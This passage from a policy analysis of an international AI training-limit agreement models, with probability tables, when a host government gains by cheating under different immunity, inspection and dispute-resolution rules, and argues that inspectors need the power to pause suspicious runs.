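Without immunity there are no inspectors, and foreign intelligence has a 40 percent chance of detecting the run in time. Inspectors raise that chance to 80 percent. Rivals who are free to bomb the campus do so 60 percent of the time and otherwise hold back because they fear a war. A neutral body confirms 75 percent of the breaches that inspectors detect, but only 10 percent if the accused government can veto the finding.

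Hackers are willing to act in 80 percent of detected cases and succeed half the time, at a cost to the owner of $1 billion. A shutdown works 90 percent of the time after a confirmed breach and costs the owner $3 billion in idle chips. The two formulas are:

*expected cost = chance that someone stops the run × loss*

*expected gain = chance that nobody stops the run × $2 billion*

| Arrangement | Chance that someone stops the run | Expected cost | Expected gain | Does cheating pay? |
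|---|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity, no inspectors | 40% × 60% = 24% | $1.44 billion | $1.52 billion | Barely |
| Unconditional immunity | 0% | $0 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Forfeiture, neutral body decides | 80% × 75% × 60% = 36% | $2.16 billion | $1.28 billion | No |
| Forfeiture, accused has a veto | 80% × 10% × 60% = 4.8% | $0.29 billion | $1.90 billion | Yes |
| Immunity from physical attack only | 80% × 80% × 50% = 32% | $0.32 billion | $1.36 billion | Yes |
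| Shutdown by inspectors | 80% × 75% × 90% = 54% | $1.62 billion | $0.92 billion | No |

A host with unconditional immunity risks nothing by cheating. Immunity that the host can lose by cheating is a stronger deterrent than no immunity at all, provided that it brings in inspectors and a neutral body can rule against the host. With these numbers, that body has to confirm at least half of the detected breaches. If it confirms fewer, rivals would deter more cheating by keeping their freedom to attack.

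Immunity also gives governments a reason to be honest. If there is a 5 percent chance that rivals wrongly suspect an honest government, and they attack in 60 percent of such cases, its expected loss is $180 million. Requiring rivals to prove a breach before attacking would remove most of that risk.

None of this would deter a government that expects the run to bring lasting dominance. If it values the run at $100 billion, cheating is worthwhile in every row of the table. MIRI makes the same point about MAIM, arguing that the possible gain is so large that a threat of delay may not outweigh it. Against such a government, only the chance of stopping the run matters, and the highest chance in the table is only slightly above 50%.

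### Who decides that a breach is proven

The draft agreement's dispute procedure gives the most powerful members a veto. A government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data center. Both also have a veto in the Security Council.

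Article XII removes the veto by letting any party act on its own evidence. But the attacker then judges its own case, and a declared site's safety would depend on the accuracy of its rivals' intelligence.

A panel of neutral states could decide by majority vote, without the accuser or the accused. Its members would depend on inspectors for the facts and would face pressure from both the United States and China. The panel would decide only whether the site broke the training limit. Governments and the Security Council would still decide the harder question of whether force was justified.

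Any such body would also be slow compared with the chips. If each of the 200,000 chips can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and runs at 40 percent of capacity, the campus reaches the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three and a half hours. In the five days allowed for an explanation, it could perform about 35 times as many. By the time the neutral panel ruled, the model would already exist, and the owner could have copied it elsewhere.

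Inspectors would therefore need the power to pause a suspicious job first and let the panel hear the arguments afterward. If the pause was wrongful, the owner would lose some computing time, for which the parties could agree to compensate them. Forfeiture could then depend mainly on whether the host obeyed the inspectors. If a government expelled them or restarted the chips against their orders, every party would know within hours without having to interpret a power reading.
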